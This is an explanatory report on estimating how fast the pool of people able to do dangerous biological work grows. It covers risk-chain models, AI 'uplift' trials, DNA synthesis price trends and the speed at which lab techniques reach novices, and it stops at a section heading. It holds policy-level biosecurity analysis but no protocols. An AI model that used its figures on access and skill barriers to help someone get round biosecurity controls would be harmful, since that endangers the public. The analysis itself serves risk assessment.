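# Measuring How Quickly the Pool of People Able to Do Dangerous Technical Work Grows

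## What is being counted, and why it cannot be counted directly

Some technical work can do serious harm, and only people with particular skills can do it. The usual example is engineering viruses. Researchers in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse of biology, want to know how many people could do such work and how fast that number is growing, because a skill held by a few hundred specialists requires different precautions from one held by a few million students. Much of biology is dual-use, which *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critical review of the policy debate, defines as the potential for the same research to serve peaceful purposes or warfare and terrorism. The review describes a dominant story in policy circles, in which biology keeps getting easier and more open to outsiders and the threat grows as a result, and disputes several parts of it as "myths". Both sides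 make claims about how many people could do this work, but nobody knows the number.

Two quantities are easy to mix up here. The credentialed pool is the number of people whose degrees or jobs suggest that they might have a skill. The capable pool is the number who could in fact complete the work if they tried. Within any group of degree holders the capable pool is at most as large as the credentialed one, and usually smaller: someone may have earned a doctorate in biology entirely at a computer. (Some capable people have no credential at all, and a count of degrees misses them.)

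Capability is also separate from intent and access. Very few people who could do harm want to, and someone both able and willing may still lack materials, money or privacy. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats these separately. The model multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could do the laboratory part, removes the share whom safeguards or the police would stop, and then applies the share who would try in a given year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts only those who can make or obtain a civilization-ending weapon and also deliver it. For nuclear weapons that count is about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although Sotos notes that weapon designs are comparatively well known. A count of people who understand the designs would be far larger. Two published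 figures for "people able to do it" can therefore differ enormously without any disagreement about the facts.

### Stock and flow

The pool is a stock that changes as people enter and leave it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 people can do a certain task today. Each year universities and employers train 5,000 more, while 3,000 retire or lose the ability through lack of practice. Next year's pool is 52,000, which is 4% larger. Counting only the newcomers would give a growth rate of 10%, and counting everyone ever trained would give a total that can never fall.

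If a constant share $d$ of the pool drops out each year and $T$ people join, then

$$S_{t+1} = (1-d)\,S_t + T$$

where $S_t$ is the pool in year $t$. With $d$ at 6% and $T$ at 5,000, the pool climbs towards $T/d$, about 83,000, and levels off there. Steady training does not give steady growth. For that, the yearly intake has to keep rising, or people have to keep their skills longer.

The pool can also grow without any extra training. If a new kit, machine or computer program makes the task easier, people who were just short of the required skill can do it almost at once. If 200,000 people are slightly short and the tool makes the task easy enough for a tenth of them, the pool gains 20,000 people that year. Degree statistics don't record the increase, because the number of graduates hasn't changed. Much of the worry about AI is about this kind of growth.

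### Why the size of the pool matters

The basic argument is multiplication. If each able person has the same small chance of trying in a given year, expected attempts rise in proportion to the number of able people. With 10,000 people and a chance of one in a million each, that is 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. With 100,000 people it is one a decade. The philosopher Toby Ord made the argument in an interview that a critic quotes in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*: as the technology spreads, the pool that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" becomes thousands or millions of times larger. Sotos gives it a formula. If $E$ people (or groups, or states) each have a yearly chance $P$ of acting, the probability that nobody has acted after $y$ years is

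$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

and the median wait is roughly $0.7/(E \times P)$ years. Double the pool and the wait halves.

All of this depends on $P$ being the same for everyone, which Sotos states as an assumption. Newly able people might be less inclined to try than those who were able before. Righetti assumes that people with science and engineering bachelor's degrees are each about a tenth as likely to try as people with doctorates in wet-lab biology (biology done by hand in a physical laboratory), and doubles the bachelor's rate in a scenario where AI coaches them. If the 90,000 newcomers in the example above were a tenth as likely to try as the people who were already able, expected attempts would rise from 0.01 a year to 0.019 instead of 0.1.

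The difference can also run the other way. Sotos considers a person who acquires the skill in order to use it, so that $P$ is 1, and one such person outweighs everyone else in the formula. *Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on essays by Holden Karnofsky, says that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to make one overlap little or not at all, and suggests that AI could let those who want to make one acquire the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the same gap between motive and expertise. On this view, the important growth is among people who are already motivated, and it barely changes a head count. If ten of them join a pool of 10,000, the count rises by only 0.1 percent. Attacks are too rare for the historical record to show which effect is larger.

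### The risk chain

Dangerous work has several stages, and a person who fails at one of them fails altogether. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model around this fact to ask whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater risk. Each actor has some amount of "power", roughly resources and ability taken together. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. An actor must pass $N$ independent steps between forming the intent and causing a biological event, and the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near one for the strongest. In symbols, an actor of power $x$ succeeds with probability

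$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} s_i(x)$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the chance of passing step $i$. If the number of actors with power $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$, the expected number of successes at that level of power is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}P(x)$. The first factor favours the weak and the second favours the strong. How many steps there are decides which one wins.

A cruder version with invented numbers shows this. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each pass any given step 10% of the time, 10 strong actors each pass it 90% of the time, and all of them try.

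| Steps required | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Cutting the number of steps from six to two hardly changes a strong actor's chance of success but multiplies a weak actor's by ten thousand. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern. The likely perpetrator of an event is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as steps disappear. They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one sets the limit. Suppose a weak actor passes an easy step 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time. Making the easy step certain raises the overall chance from 0.09% to 0.1%, while making the actor ten times as likely to pass the hard step raises it to 0.9%. This matters for every measurement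 of the pool, because even a large improvement on a step that was not the main obstacle adds almost nobody.

Researchers dispute how uneven the steps are. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it, that new technology has not made it easier, and that poorly resourced actors therefore cannot produce an agent of global consequence. Montague presents this as correcting Sandberg and Nelson, and reads them as saying that weak actors make up most of the danger. But in their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson say the opposite about long chains, and in their model a single enormous step would hold back everyone below a certain power. The two papers are therefore closer than Montague suggests. Montague bases the estimate of the step's difficulty on theoretical argument because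 empirical data are missing.

The steps may also not be independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same product but defines each factor as the chance of passing a stage given that the actor has passed all the earlier ones, because a team with the laboratory skill for one stage is more likely to have it for the next. If half of a group can pass each of five steps, about 3% of the group passes all five when the steps are independent, but 50% does when the same half passes every step. A researcher who tests each step on different people and multiplies the results may therefore get an estimate of the capable pool that is many times too small.

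### What stands in for the count

Researchers estimate the size of the capable pool using proxies, things they can count in place of the pool, because they cannot ask a sample of people to do the dangerous work and see who succeeds. Most of those who could do it have never tried and may not know that they could, and the few with bad intentions have good reason to hide.

The price of synthetic DNA shows how much the cost of one input has fallen. The time a new technique takes to spread from its inventors to students gives some indication of how fast the skill required falls, at least for techniques that people want to teach. Degree statistics measure the credentialed pool, but its size depends heavily on where one draws the line (Sotos found about 1.6 million names on papers about genetic techniques over eight years, but only about 180,000 that appeared on five or more papers). Laboratory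 automation indicates how much manual work machines can take over. Written tests of knowledge compare AI models' scores with experts' scores. Trials in which volunteers attempt real laboratory tasks, with and without AI, come closest to measuring capability itself, though the tasks are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and personal teaching and that written instructions do not convey, is the biggest reason a proxy can fail to track the pool. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* contrasts it with explicit or book knowledge, and cites Collins's argument that it matters even for a bread machine that comes with a manual. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with a team that had synthesized a virus, which suggest that repeating the experiment is slow and difficult even for virologists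 who know the system. How much this barrier still matters is contested, and the main evidence is the history of well-funded groups that failed. But if it matters at all, cheaper materials and free instructions will enlarge the capable pool by less than they seem to.

### Uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with doing the same work using only the internet. Organisations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, that the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between one model version and the next. The word also implies a gain, but a trial can find no effect or a harmful one.

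*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates uplift in knowledge from "real uplift", which occurs when an untrained person becomes able to do the work competently with their own hands. Only real uplift adds to the capable pool. If a tool raises the completion rate in a group of a million people from 1% to 3%, the pool grows by 20,000. The pool does not grow if the tool only helps people who could already finish to finish faster, or if it raises everyone's written score without raising the completion rate.

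A result from one group also does not carry over to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A study can also show little uplift if most people can finish the task without AI. In the pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of the five volunteers without AI finished a routine task within two attempts, with some expert help when they got stuck. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' view that biological data are themselves uncertain and vary from one setting to another, which makes it hard to set a baseline for comparison.

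### Why biology, and what stays unpublished

Most of the public evidence concerns biology, because skill is one of the main barriers to dangerous biological work. The equipment is common and the materials are abundant in nature, so a count of skilled people is more informative than it would be for nuclear weapons. States can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, as Romero-Severson and colleagues point out, so the number of people who understand the physics matters less. Several AI companies also test their models for biological capabilities before release, and those tests have produced much of the recent data.

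Researchers withhold some of the evidence because publishing or sharing it could make it easier for others to cause harm. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, calls this danger "dual-use information risks." Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that sharing an idea with one key researcher can sometimes secure almost all of its benefit while avoiding most of the risk that it reaches a bad actor. Romero-Severson and colleagues also put safety first among their criteria for choosing an experimental task. The task must involve no hazardous material, and no likely mistake may create any. Published success rates therefore come from harmless stand-ins. Outsiders can only partly check how closely a stand-in resembles the dangerous work, because a full comparison would itself be the kind of information researchers withhold.

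## The price of synthetic DNA since 2000

The price of synthetic DNA has one of the longest public records of any proxy for the number of people able to do dangerous technical work. A machine builds synthetic DNA letter by letter from a sequence on a computer, so biologists can now order a gene from a company instead of copying it out of an organism. Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst, has tracked the price since 2000, and policy papers often cite its fall alongside claims that more people can do dangerous work. The price has fallen less, and less evenly, than the usual figures suggest, and its fall is only loosely connected to the number of capable people.

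### What Carlson's curves plot

Carlson began collecting figures in the summer of 2000, while trying to forecast the industry decades ahead, and published them in 2003 in "The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies". Other people named the charts "Carlson curves", and a 2006 article in *The Economist* popularized the name. The latest version is *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), on Carlson's website, synthesis.cc.

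Carlson's first chart shows the price in dollars per base, or letter of DNA. It has separate lines for reading DNA (sequencing), writing short strands (oligonucleotides, or oligos) and writing whole genes, which makers assemble from oligos. The second chart shows productivity, the number of bases one person can read or write in a day using instruments that anyone can buy. Carlson also plots the number of transistors on a computer chip there, for comparison with Moore's law, the observation that this number doubles about every two years.

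The data come from price surveys and interviews with people in the industry. In the early years, Carlson phoned people to ask how much time and effort they were putting in, and searched journal articles and technical notes for anything about how instruments performed. Data were so scarce that one reviewer of the 2003 paper knew of none showing exponential improvement in sequencing. Carlson says that data quality still depends on what people disclose and how much time he can spend, and he would welcome a better data set from someone with more resources. Each point is therefore one well-informed person's estimate of the going rate, with no error bars. Carlson (2018), *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA*, notes that market prices for genes vary by up to a factor of ten with the composition and complexity of the sequence.

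### Reading became cheap much faster than writing

These are some of the prices Carlson has released, in US dollars per base:

| Year | Reading | Writing short strands | Writing genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.00075 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2012 | 0.0000016 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2014 | 0.0000016 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | 0.0000000016 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

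Between 2003 and 2014 the price of reading fell about 31,000-fold, the price of genes 27-fold and the price of short strands only 2.5-fold.

The last figure for reading DNA looks wrong, or at least not comparable with the earlier ones. It first appears in 2015 and is a thousand times lower than the figure for the year before. At that price, reading a human genome of 3.2 billion letters would cost about $5, when sellers were advertising $1,000. The earlier figures were for finished sequence, which requires reading each letter many times, so the later ones may be for raw data. Carlson stopped tracking sequencing prices independently long ago and refers readers to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's figures. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* reproduces those figures for 2001 to 2022.

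*Emerging biotech atlas part two*, which the European think tank CFG updated in August 2026, shows the same divergence. It puts the price of reading a human genome at €1 million in 2007 and as little as €100 to €200 now, and the price of writing DNA at €0.1 to €0.3 per letter. At the lower figure, writing as many letters as a human genome contains would cost €320 million, though no one can currently assemble that many.

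One person could synthesize about 15,000 bases of DNA a day in 1997 and 2.5 million in 2007, a doubling every 16 months. The line for synthesis on the productivity chart then stops, because Carlson reported in a 2025 update that no new synthesis instruments or relevant performance figures had come out since 2008. The number of bases one person could sequence in a day rose from 200 million in 2007 to 54 billion in 2012, doubling every seven or eight months.

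Writing may have kept improving despite the missing line, because the big suppliers build their own machines and keep the performance figures private. Carlson's 2018 chapter reports, from a personal communication, that one of these suppliers, Agilent, was making more than 30 billion bases a day on arrays, chips that grow many different strands at once in tiny amounts. Some new instruments also seem to be on sale. CFG describes DNA Script's benchtop synthesizer, priced at about $200,000, and Carlson wrote in an earlier update that he had not worked out the productivity of any new machines on the market. The public record of writing productivity is almost two decades out of date, and nobody outside the companies can extend it.

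### Why there is no Moore's law for DNA

People often call the curves a Moore's law for biology, a comparison Carlson has objected to from early on. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, Carlson (2005) says the plots were meant to give a sense of how technology was raising laboratory productivity, "rather than to provide a quantitative prediction of the future". He did guess that productivity would rise at least as fast as the curves showed, because biology is cheap and needs no billion-dollar factories. That guess held up well for reading DNA, but the public data on writing DNA ran out about three years later.

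Carlson explains the difference mostly in economic terms. He describes Moore's law as Intel's business plan. A chip factory cost about $1 billion in 2000 and later about $10 billion, so Intel had to plan years ahead, and it chose a pace it could sustain and its competitors could not. Intel could cut the price of a transistor steadily because every new product needed more transistors than the last, and sales grew faster than prices fell. No company controls the pace of DNA technology in this way. DNA reading improved faster than Moore's law once several companies with different technologies began competing, from about 2006. Makers of short strands kept using the same basic, decades-old chemistry, so they had little basis for competing with one another.

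Demand for DNA also differs from demand for transistors. A phone contains billions of transistors, but a company that makes a drug in engineered cells needs, in principle, only one correct copy of the DNA, which the cells then replicate. If the price of genes falls tenfold, sellers must ship ten times as much DNA to keep their revenue level, and they have struggled to do that. *On DNA and Transistors*, a 2016 post on synthesis.cc, cites a market survey that valued worldwide sales of synthetic genes in 2014 at $137 million, less than half of Carlson's estimate. An industry that small has limited money to invent a new chemistry.

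### Price and cost

Until 2014, Carlson labelled the price chart "cost", although it showed what buyers pay rather than what makers spend. He changed the label in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, explaining that the difference hardly mattered while the figures were moving by as much as a factor of ten in a year. It mattered by 2014 because prices had "stopped falling precipitously".

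The distinction between price and cost matters because DNA companies have often sold below cost. Some do it to attract customers for other services, some do it to keep a large operation running for their own projects, and others went bankrupt. Gen9, an American start-up, was selling genes for about 7 cents a base in 2013, and SynBioBeta reported that it later advertised prices as low as 3 cents per base pair to buyers of very large quantities. The head of Cambrian Genomics, another start-up, suggested that costs would immediately fall by a factor of 100,000. Carlson's 2018 chapter lists both start-ups among the companies that went bankrupt or were acquired.

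When investors cover part of the cost, a low price makes the technology look more advanced than it is. As Carlson writes, there is "no technological determinism here," and the price can rise again if sellers can no longer afford the losses or if competitors disappear.

### List prices up to 2026

Sellers' own prices can be used to check the curves, as long as the products match. A gene fragment is a loose piece of double-stranded DNA that may contain errors, and the buyer does any remaining work. A cloned gene comes from a single verified copy and costs more. Short strands made on arrays are far cheaper than either, at $0.00001 to $0.001 per base in Carlson's 2025 update, but they are a raw material for genes. The public numbers on these strands are "terrible", according to an earlier synthesis.cc post.

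Prices are also hard to compare because some are quoted per base and others per base pair. DNA has two strands, so a gene 1,000 base pairs long contains 2,000 bases. When the supplier GenScript reported an average price of $0.34 per base pair for 2014, Carlson thought it too high and halved it to $0.17 per base. Twist Bioscience, a large American maker, seems to use the two terms interchangeably. Its 2020 prospectus, reproduced in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, lists fragments at $0.07 and cloned genes at $0.09 "per base pair", and its current price page, *Gene Synthesis*, lists the same prices "per base".

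Labmate Online's *A New Tool for Synthetic Biology Researchers* (2012) reports that Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) launched gene fragments at $99 for up to 500 base pairs. In July 2025, IDT (2025) advertised fragments from $0.07 per base pair, and in January 2026 Elegen, a Californian company, cut its prices to a similar level.

| Date | Seller | Fragments or linear DNA | Cloned genes or plasmids |
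|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | IDT | just under $0.20 | |
| 2020 | Twist | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| July 2025 | IDT | from $0.07 | |
| January 2026 | Elegen | from $0.07 | from $0.12 |
| Current page, undated | Twist | from $0.07 | from $0.09 |

GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis & DNA Synthesis Services* also advertises $0.07. List prices have therefore barely moved since 2020, and several competing sellers now advertise the same price. Buyers get more for that price than they did, which a price curve doesn't show. Twist quoted six to nine business days for fragments in 2020 and now ships some in two, and Elegen sells linear DNA of cloned quality at the price of an ordinary fragment.

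Carlson's figure of $0.02 for 2017 is lower than any of these list prices, including those from nine years later. Converting $0.07 per base pair to a price per base gives $0.035, which explains part of the difference. Discounts for large orders may explain the rest, since Carlson's interviews cover the prices big customers pay, which price lists leave out.

### How the halving time depends on the choice of prices

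A halving time is the usual way to summarise a falling price. If a price falls from $P_0$ to $P_1$ in $t$ years, then

$$T_{1/2} = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (P_0/P_1)}$$

IDT's fragments cost $99/500 = $0.198 per base pair in April 2012 and $0.07 in July 2025, 13.2 years later. The price fell by a factor of 2.83, so the halving time is 13.2 × 0.693 / 1.040, or about 8.8 years. Even this may be too fast, because the $0.07 is a starting price across several kinds of fragment and may belong to a cheaper kind than the one IDT launched in 2012. (None of these prices allows for inflation.)

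Other choices give very different answers:

| Product and source | Period | Change in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments, IDT | 2012–2025 | $0.198 to $0.07 | 8.8 years |
| Cloned genes, Twist | 2020 to current page | none | none |
| Short strands, Carlson | 2003–2017 | $0.15 to $0.05 | 8.8 years |
| Genes, Carlson | 2002–2007 | $8 to $0.50 | 1.25 years |
| Genes, Carlson | 2009–2014 | $0.39 to $0.15 | 3.6 years |
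| Genes, Carlson | 2014–2017 | $0.15 to $0.02 | 1 year |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that DNA synthesis costs "have been halving every 15 months", and cites a 2009 paper by Carlson. Carlson's gene prices fell at exactly that rate from 2002 to 2007, but the rate has not held since. If gene prices had kept halving every 15 months from $0.39 per base in 2009, a base would have cost about 0.005 cents in 2025, less than a thousandth of the list price.

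The claim of a thousandfold fall has a similar problem. Esvelt (2021) testified to the US House of Representatives that synthetic genes had become a thousand times cheaper since 2002, the year researchers first built an infectious virus from synthetic DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) repeats the claim and gives a starting price of more than $10 per base pair. A thousandfold fall from $10 would bring the price to one cent, but the list price is seven cents, a fall of about 140-fold. Carlson's series shows a 400-fold fall, from $8 in 2002 to $0.02 in 2017, and exceeds a thousandfold only if the starting point is moved back to 1999, when genes cost $25 a base. WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper* (2019) reports a smaller fall, from about a dollar per base pair to under ten cents in a decade, which is a halving time of about three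 years.

The dispute over the current price involves small sums for a single buyer. A gene of 1,000 base pairs cost roughly $10,000 in 2002. It now costs $70 if the list prices are right, or $10 if the thousandfold claim is right. Hardly anyone able to use the gene could afford $10 but not $70.

### From price to people

The 2024 paper reports the thousandfold fall in price alongside a rise in the number of people with the necessary skills, from dozens to many thousands, but does not claim that one caused the other. In a 2020 report, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expected falling costs to help widen "the range of people using synthetic DNA". That is plausible, but more users would not necessarily mean more people able to do dangerous work, because a lower price mostly improves access to one material for people who already know what to do with it.

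Access also has an upper limit. If $S$ people have the skill for some task and a share $a(p)$ of them can afford the DNA at price $p$, then $S \times a(p)$ people have both the skill and access to the DNA. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, this number can't exceed $S$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $S$ stays at 10,000 as the price falls, and that 10% of these people could afford the 2002 price and 99% can afford today's. The fall in price has given 8,900 more of them access. Another tenfold fall could add at most 100, although it would look as large as any earlier tenfold fall on Carlson's logarithmic chart.

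Carlson also argues that cheaper DNA barely reduces a company's development costs. If developing a product costs $50 million, cutting the DNA bill from $50,000 to $500 saves about 0.1% of the total. In the 2014 post, he expected no great rise in orders until the rest of the work (building, testing and measuring) also became cheaper.

Sales figures don't measure how many people buy synthetic genes. Carlson estimated that suppliers shipped about a billion bases of genes in 2014, or roughly a million genes. A year later, a single contract between Twist and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks covered 100 million bases, which Ginkgo put at a tenth of the world market. Carlson knew of only Ginkgo and a few other customers whose use of synthetic genes was growing by 20% a year. Much of the growth in volume may therefore come from a few large customers ordering more, which adds nobody to the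 pool. In his 2018 chapter, Carlson says that the customer base is growing and that he expects start-ups, community laboratories and individuals to join it, but he doesn't give a count.

Cheap DNA can enlarge the pool of capable people when buying it replaces skilled work. According to Carlson, ordering a gene already costs less than having a graduate student clone it by hand, and one very large buyer told him that it could outsource all its assembly if prices fell another tenfold. Carlson replied that this buyer actually needed DNA that worked inside a particular organism, and that most of the expense lies in putting it there and testing it. If those later steps are also the harder ones in the risk chain, services, kits and automated laboratories that perform them would matter more than a further fall in the price of DNA.

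The lower price also lets people afford more failed attempts. Ten failed attempts with a 1,000-base gene would have used $80,000 of DNA at Carlson's 2002 price, compared with $700 at today's. People who learn by trial and error can now make many more attempts, which is probably the most direct way the fall in price has helped people gain skill. No published data show how many people have gained skill this way.

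The price is still worth tracking because it can drop suddenly. In March 2016 Carlson estimated that gene prices were falling by about 5% a year, but his later table shows that they fell by four-fifths between 2014 and 2016. The 2018 chapter predicts more such drops as new technologies arrive, rather than a smooth trend, and a new chemistry could cause one at any time. For estimating how many people can do the work, the difference between the price of a fragment and the price of a cloned gene may be more useful than either price alone, since it is roughly what a buyer pays to have someone else do the cloning, which takes skill. At Twist that difference is two cents per base pair, or $20 for a gene of 1,000 base pairs, and it has not changed since 2020.

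## How long new laboratory techniques take to reach people with little training

A new laboratory technique usually begins with one group of specialists. It gets easier as companies sell ready-made materials and teachers learn how to explain it, until people with little training can use it. The time this takes is another proxy for the growth of the capable pool, and it is more closely tied to skill than the price of DNA is. Jackson, Sumner and colleagues at Gryphon Scientific, an American research company, measured this time for 22 general techniques in *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (2019). The techniques first appeared between 1937 and 2012 and ranged from protein purification to the genome-editing method CRISPR. They found that newer techniques had spread faster than older ones, and forecast that a technique from 2020 would reach people with only school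 biology in a little over four years. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work.

Newer techniques probably spread faster, but the forecast is much less certain than it looks and mostly concerns what people can do in a classroom.

### The milestones

Jackson and colleagues searched published papers, government reports, company histories and online course materials for the dates of several milestones. Some are recorded events: another laboratory repeats the technique, a company sells equipment or materials for it, a company performs it for a fee, or a university teaches it in a laboratory class. The others are the researchers' own ratings of how much skill and money a person would need at each stage of a technique's history, on a four-level scale from very high to low. High skill means postgraduate or industrial experience, medium skill means a bachelor's degree or the equivalent,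 and low skill means nothing beyond secondary-school biology. Medium funds buy some equipment, and low funds buy hardly any.

| Milestone | Basis | Techniques with a date | Median years to reach it | Forecast, technique from 2020 | Forecast, technique from 2030 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by another laboratory | record | 22 | 1 | | | |
| Sold as a product | record | 22 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
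| Usable with medium skill | rating | 22 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Usable with medium funds | rating | 22 | 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| Taught in a university class | record | 21 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| Usable with low funds | rating | 14 | 12 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Usable with low skill | rating | 17 | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.63 |
| Offered as a paid service | record | 19 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

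Specialists copy one another quickly. Other laboratories had repeated 17 of the 22 techniques within a year and all 22 within four years. Most of the delay comes later, between when experts can use a technique and when beginners can.

A paid service is a different kind of milestone because buyers don't have to learn the technique. Jackson and colleagues generally treat services as open to people with low skill, though not necessarily to people with little money. They expect services for new techniques to appear within about two years, before people with low skill can perform the techniques themselves. A service would enlarge the pool of capable people only for work in which that technique was the main obstacle, and only while companies accept the orders.

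For 11 of the 17 techniques with a low-skill date, that date is the year the technique first appeared in a university class. Similarly, for 13 of the 22 techniques, the medium-skill date is the year a product went on sale. Jackson and colleagues say they take a technique's appearance in a class as a sign that people with few resources can use it. They also argue that the skill ratings are informative because their trends resemble those in the recorded events. This agreement is weak evidence, since for most of the techniques the rating and the event share a date.

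The label "low skill" understates the help and training that students in a class have. The instructor has chosen an exercise that works, prepared the materials and is there when something goes wrong, so a student who finishes the exercise may not be able to repeat it alone. A university student has also usually studied more biology than a school leaver.

Each of the 22 techniques is also a single tool, and most projects need several. PCR, which copies DNA, and phage display, which screens proteins, both date from 1985. People with little training could use PCR after 6 years but phage display only after 24, so they could not have done a project that needed both until 2009. A median across techniques therefore understates how long people with little training wait before they can do a whole project.

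### How the forecast works

The forecast assumes that the delay shrinks by the same percentage every year. If $T(y)$ is the delay for a technique that first appears in year $y$, then

$$T(y) = T(2020) \times r^{(y-2020)/10}$$

where $r$ is the ratio between one decade's delay and the previous decade's. For low skill, $r$ = 3.3/4.3 = 0.77, so the delay falls by 23% per decade and halves about every 26 years. The formula gives 3.8 years for a technique from 2025, which matches the published forecast.

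To find such a curve, a researcher takes the logarithm of each delay, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line, and then fits the line with the smallest squared errors. Jackson and colleagues print the slope as −0.03 and the intercept as 54.9. Put into the formula, these give

$$e^{\,54.9 - 0.03 \times 2020} \approx 0.003 \text{ years}$$

or about a day. The slope is multiplied by 2,020, so a tiny rounding error in it ruins the answer. Refitting the line to the 17 delays in the paper gives a slope of −0.0265 and reproduces both forecasts, 4.3 and 3.3 years.

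The low-skill curve has an R² of 0.63, which means it leaves 37% of the variation in the delays unexplained. For a technique from 1985, it gives a delay of about 11 years, but PCR took 6 and phage display took 24. The 95% confidence bands drawn by Jackson and colleagues show only the uncertainty in the average curve. Calculated from the same 17 delays, the band for 2020 runs from about 2.6 to 7.2 years. The equivalent range for any one new technique runs from about 1.5 to 12 years, assuming the trend continues.

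Jackson and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that each generation of techniques spreads faster than the last. It doesn't support the word "accelerating" in their title, or their statement that the fall in these delays "has been accelerating". On their own curve, the delay falls by a constant percentage, so the number of years saved shrinks, from nearly four between 1970 and 1980 to one between 2020 and 2030.

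### Techniques that haven't spread yet

The biggest problem with this method is that it includes only techniques that have already spread, so any recent technique in the data must have spread quickly. A technique from 2010 that takes 25 years to reach beginners can't appear in the data until 2035.

A small invented data set shows how much this can matter. Suppose that specialists introduce four techniques at the start of every decade, and that these always take 5, 15, 25 and 35 years to reach people with low skill. The true speed never changes, and the true average is always 20 years. A researcher collects the data in 2018:

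| Techniques from | Years elapsed by 2018 | Delays the researcher can see | Average delay seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 48 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1980 | 38 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1990 | 28 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 |
| 2000 | 18 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 2010 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Techniques seem to spread four times as fast in 2010 as in 1980. An exponential curve fitted to these 14 points falls by 22% per decade, almost the same rate as the real curve. It forecasts a delay of about five years for 2020, but the correct figure is still 20 years.

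Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they could capture only recent techniques that spread relatively quickly. They call this limitation minor because the trend holds across the whole period they studied.

They are partly right. Missing data can hide slow new techniques but not fast old ones, except any that have gone out of use, because the study chose techniques in wide use today. If speed had never changed, some of the old techniques should have spread quickly, but all nine of the dated techniques from before 1985 took at least 11 years to reach people with little training. Six of the eight from 1985 onwards took nine years or less. In the invented data, by contrast, every decade has a technique that took five years, and R² is only 0.17.

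The size of the effect is much less certain. One check uses only techniques from 1978 or earlier. These had all had at least 40 years to spread by 2018, as long as the slowest delay in the data, so the cut-off should hardly affect them. In a curve fitted to those nine points, the delay falls by 17% per decade and is 6.8 years for a technique from 2020, compared with 4.3. With so few points, the data are also compatible with no speed-up.

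Missing dates for two techniques also change the 2020 forecast by about a year and a half, depending on how they are treated. The three newest techniques are all methods of editing genomes, and only CRISPR has a low-skill date. Jackson and colleagues found no evidence that zinc-finger editing (2001) or TALEN editing (2010) had reached people with low skill, so the fit excludes both. But universities were teaching the two methods in classes after nine and two years, respectively. The forecast falls to 3.7 years if those class dates count as low-skill dates, as they do for most of the other techniques, and rises to at least 5.2 if neither method had reached low skill before 2018.

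Jackson and colleagues argue that gaps in the records make their forecasts too slow, if anything, because a researcher who misses the earliest evidence will date a milestone too late. That holds if the errors are equally large for all techniques. But online course materials are probably much scarcer for the 1970s than for the 2000s, so the errors are likely to be larger for older techniques. This would exaggerate how much the spread of techniques has sped up and make the forecasts too fast.

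The calendar dates hint at something like this. Eight of the 17 techniques reached people with little training between 1986 and 1996, although their inventors had introduced them between 1948 and 1985. Universities may have equipped their teaching laboratories for molecular biology in those years, or the records may simply begin then. In either case, a single change that can't happen again made the older techniques look slow.

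Finally, Jackson and colleagues picked techniques that had become standard, so their forecast applies only to new techniques that also become standard. Nobody knows in advance which ones will. A technique that proves finicky, or is soon replaced by a better one, may never reach beginners.

### The objection to the word "democratization"

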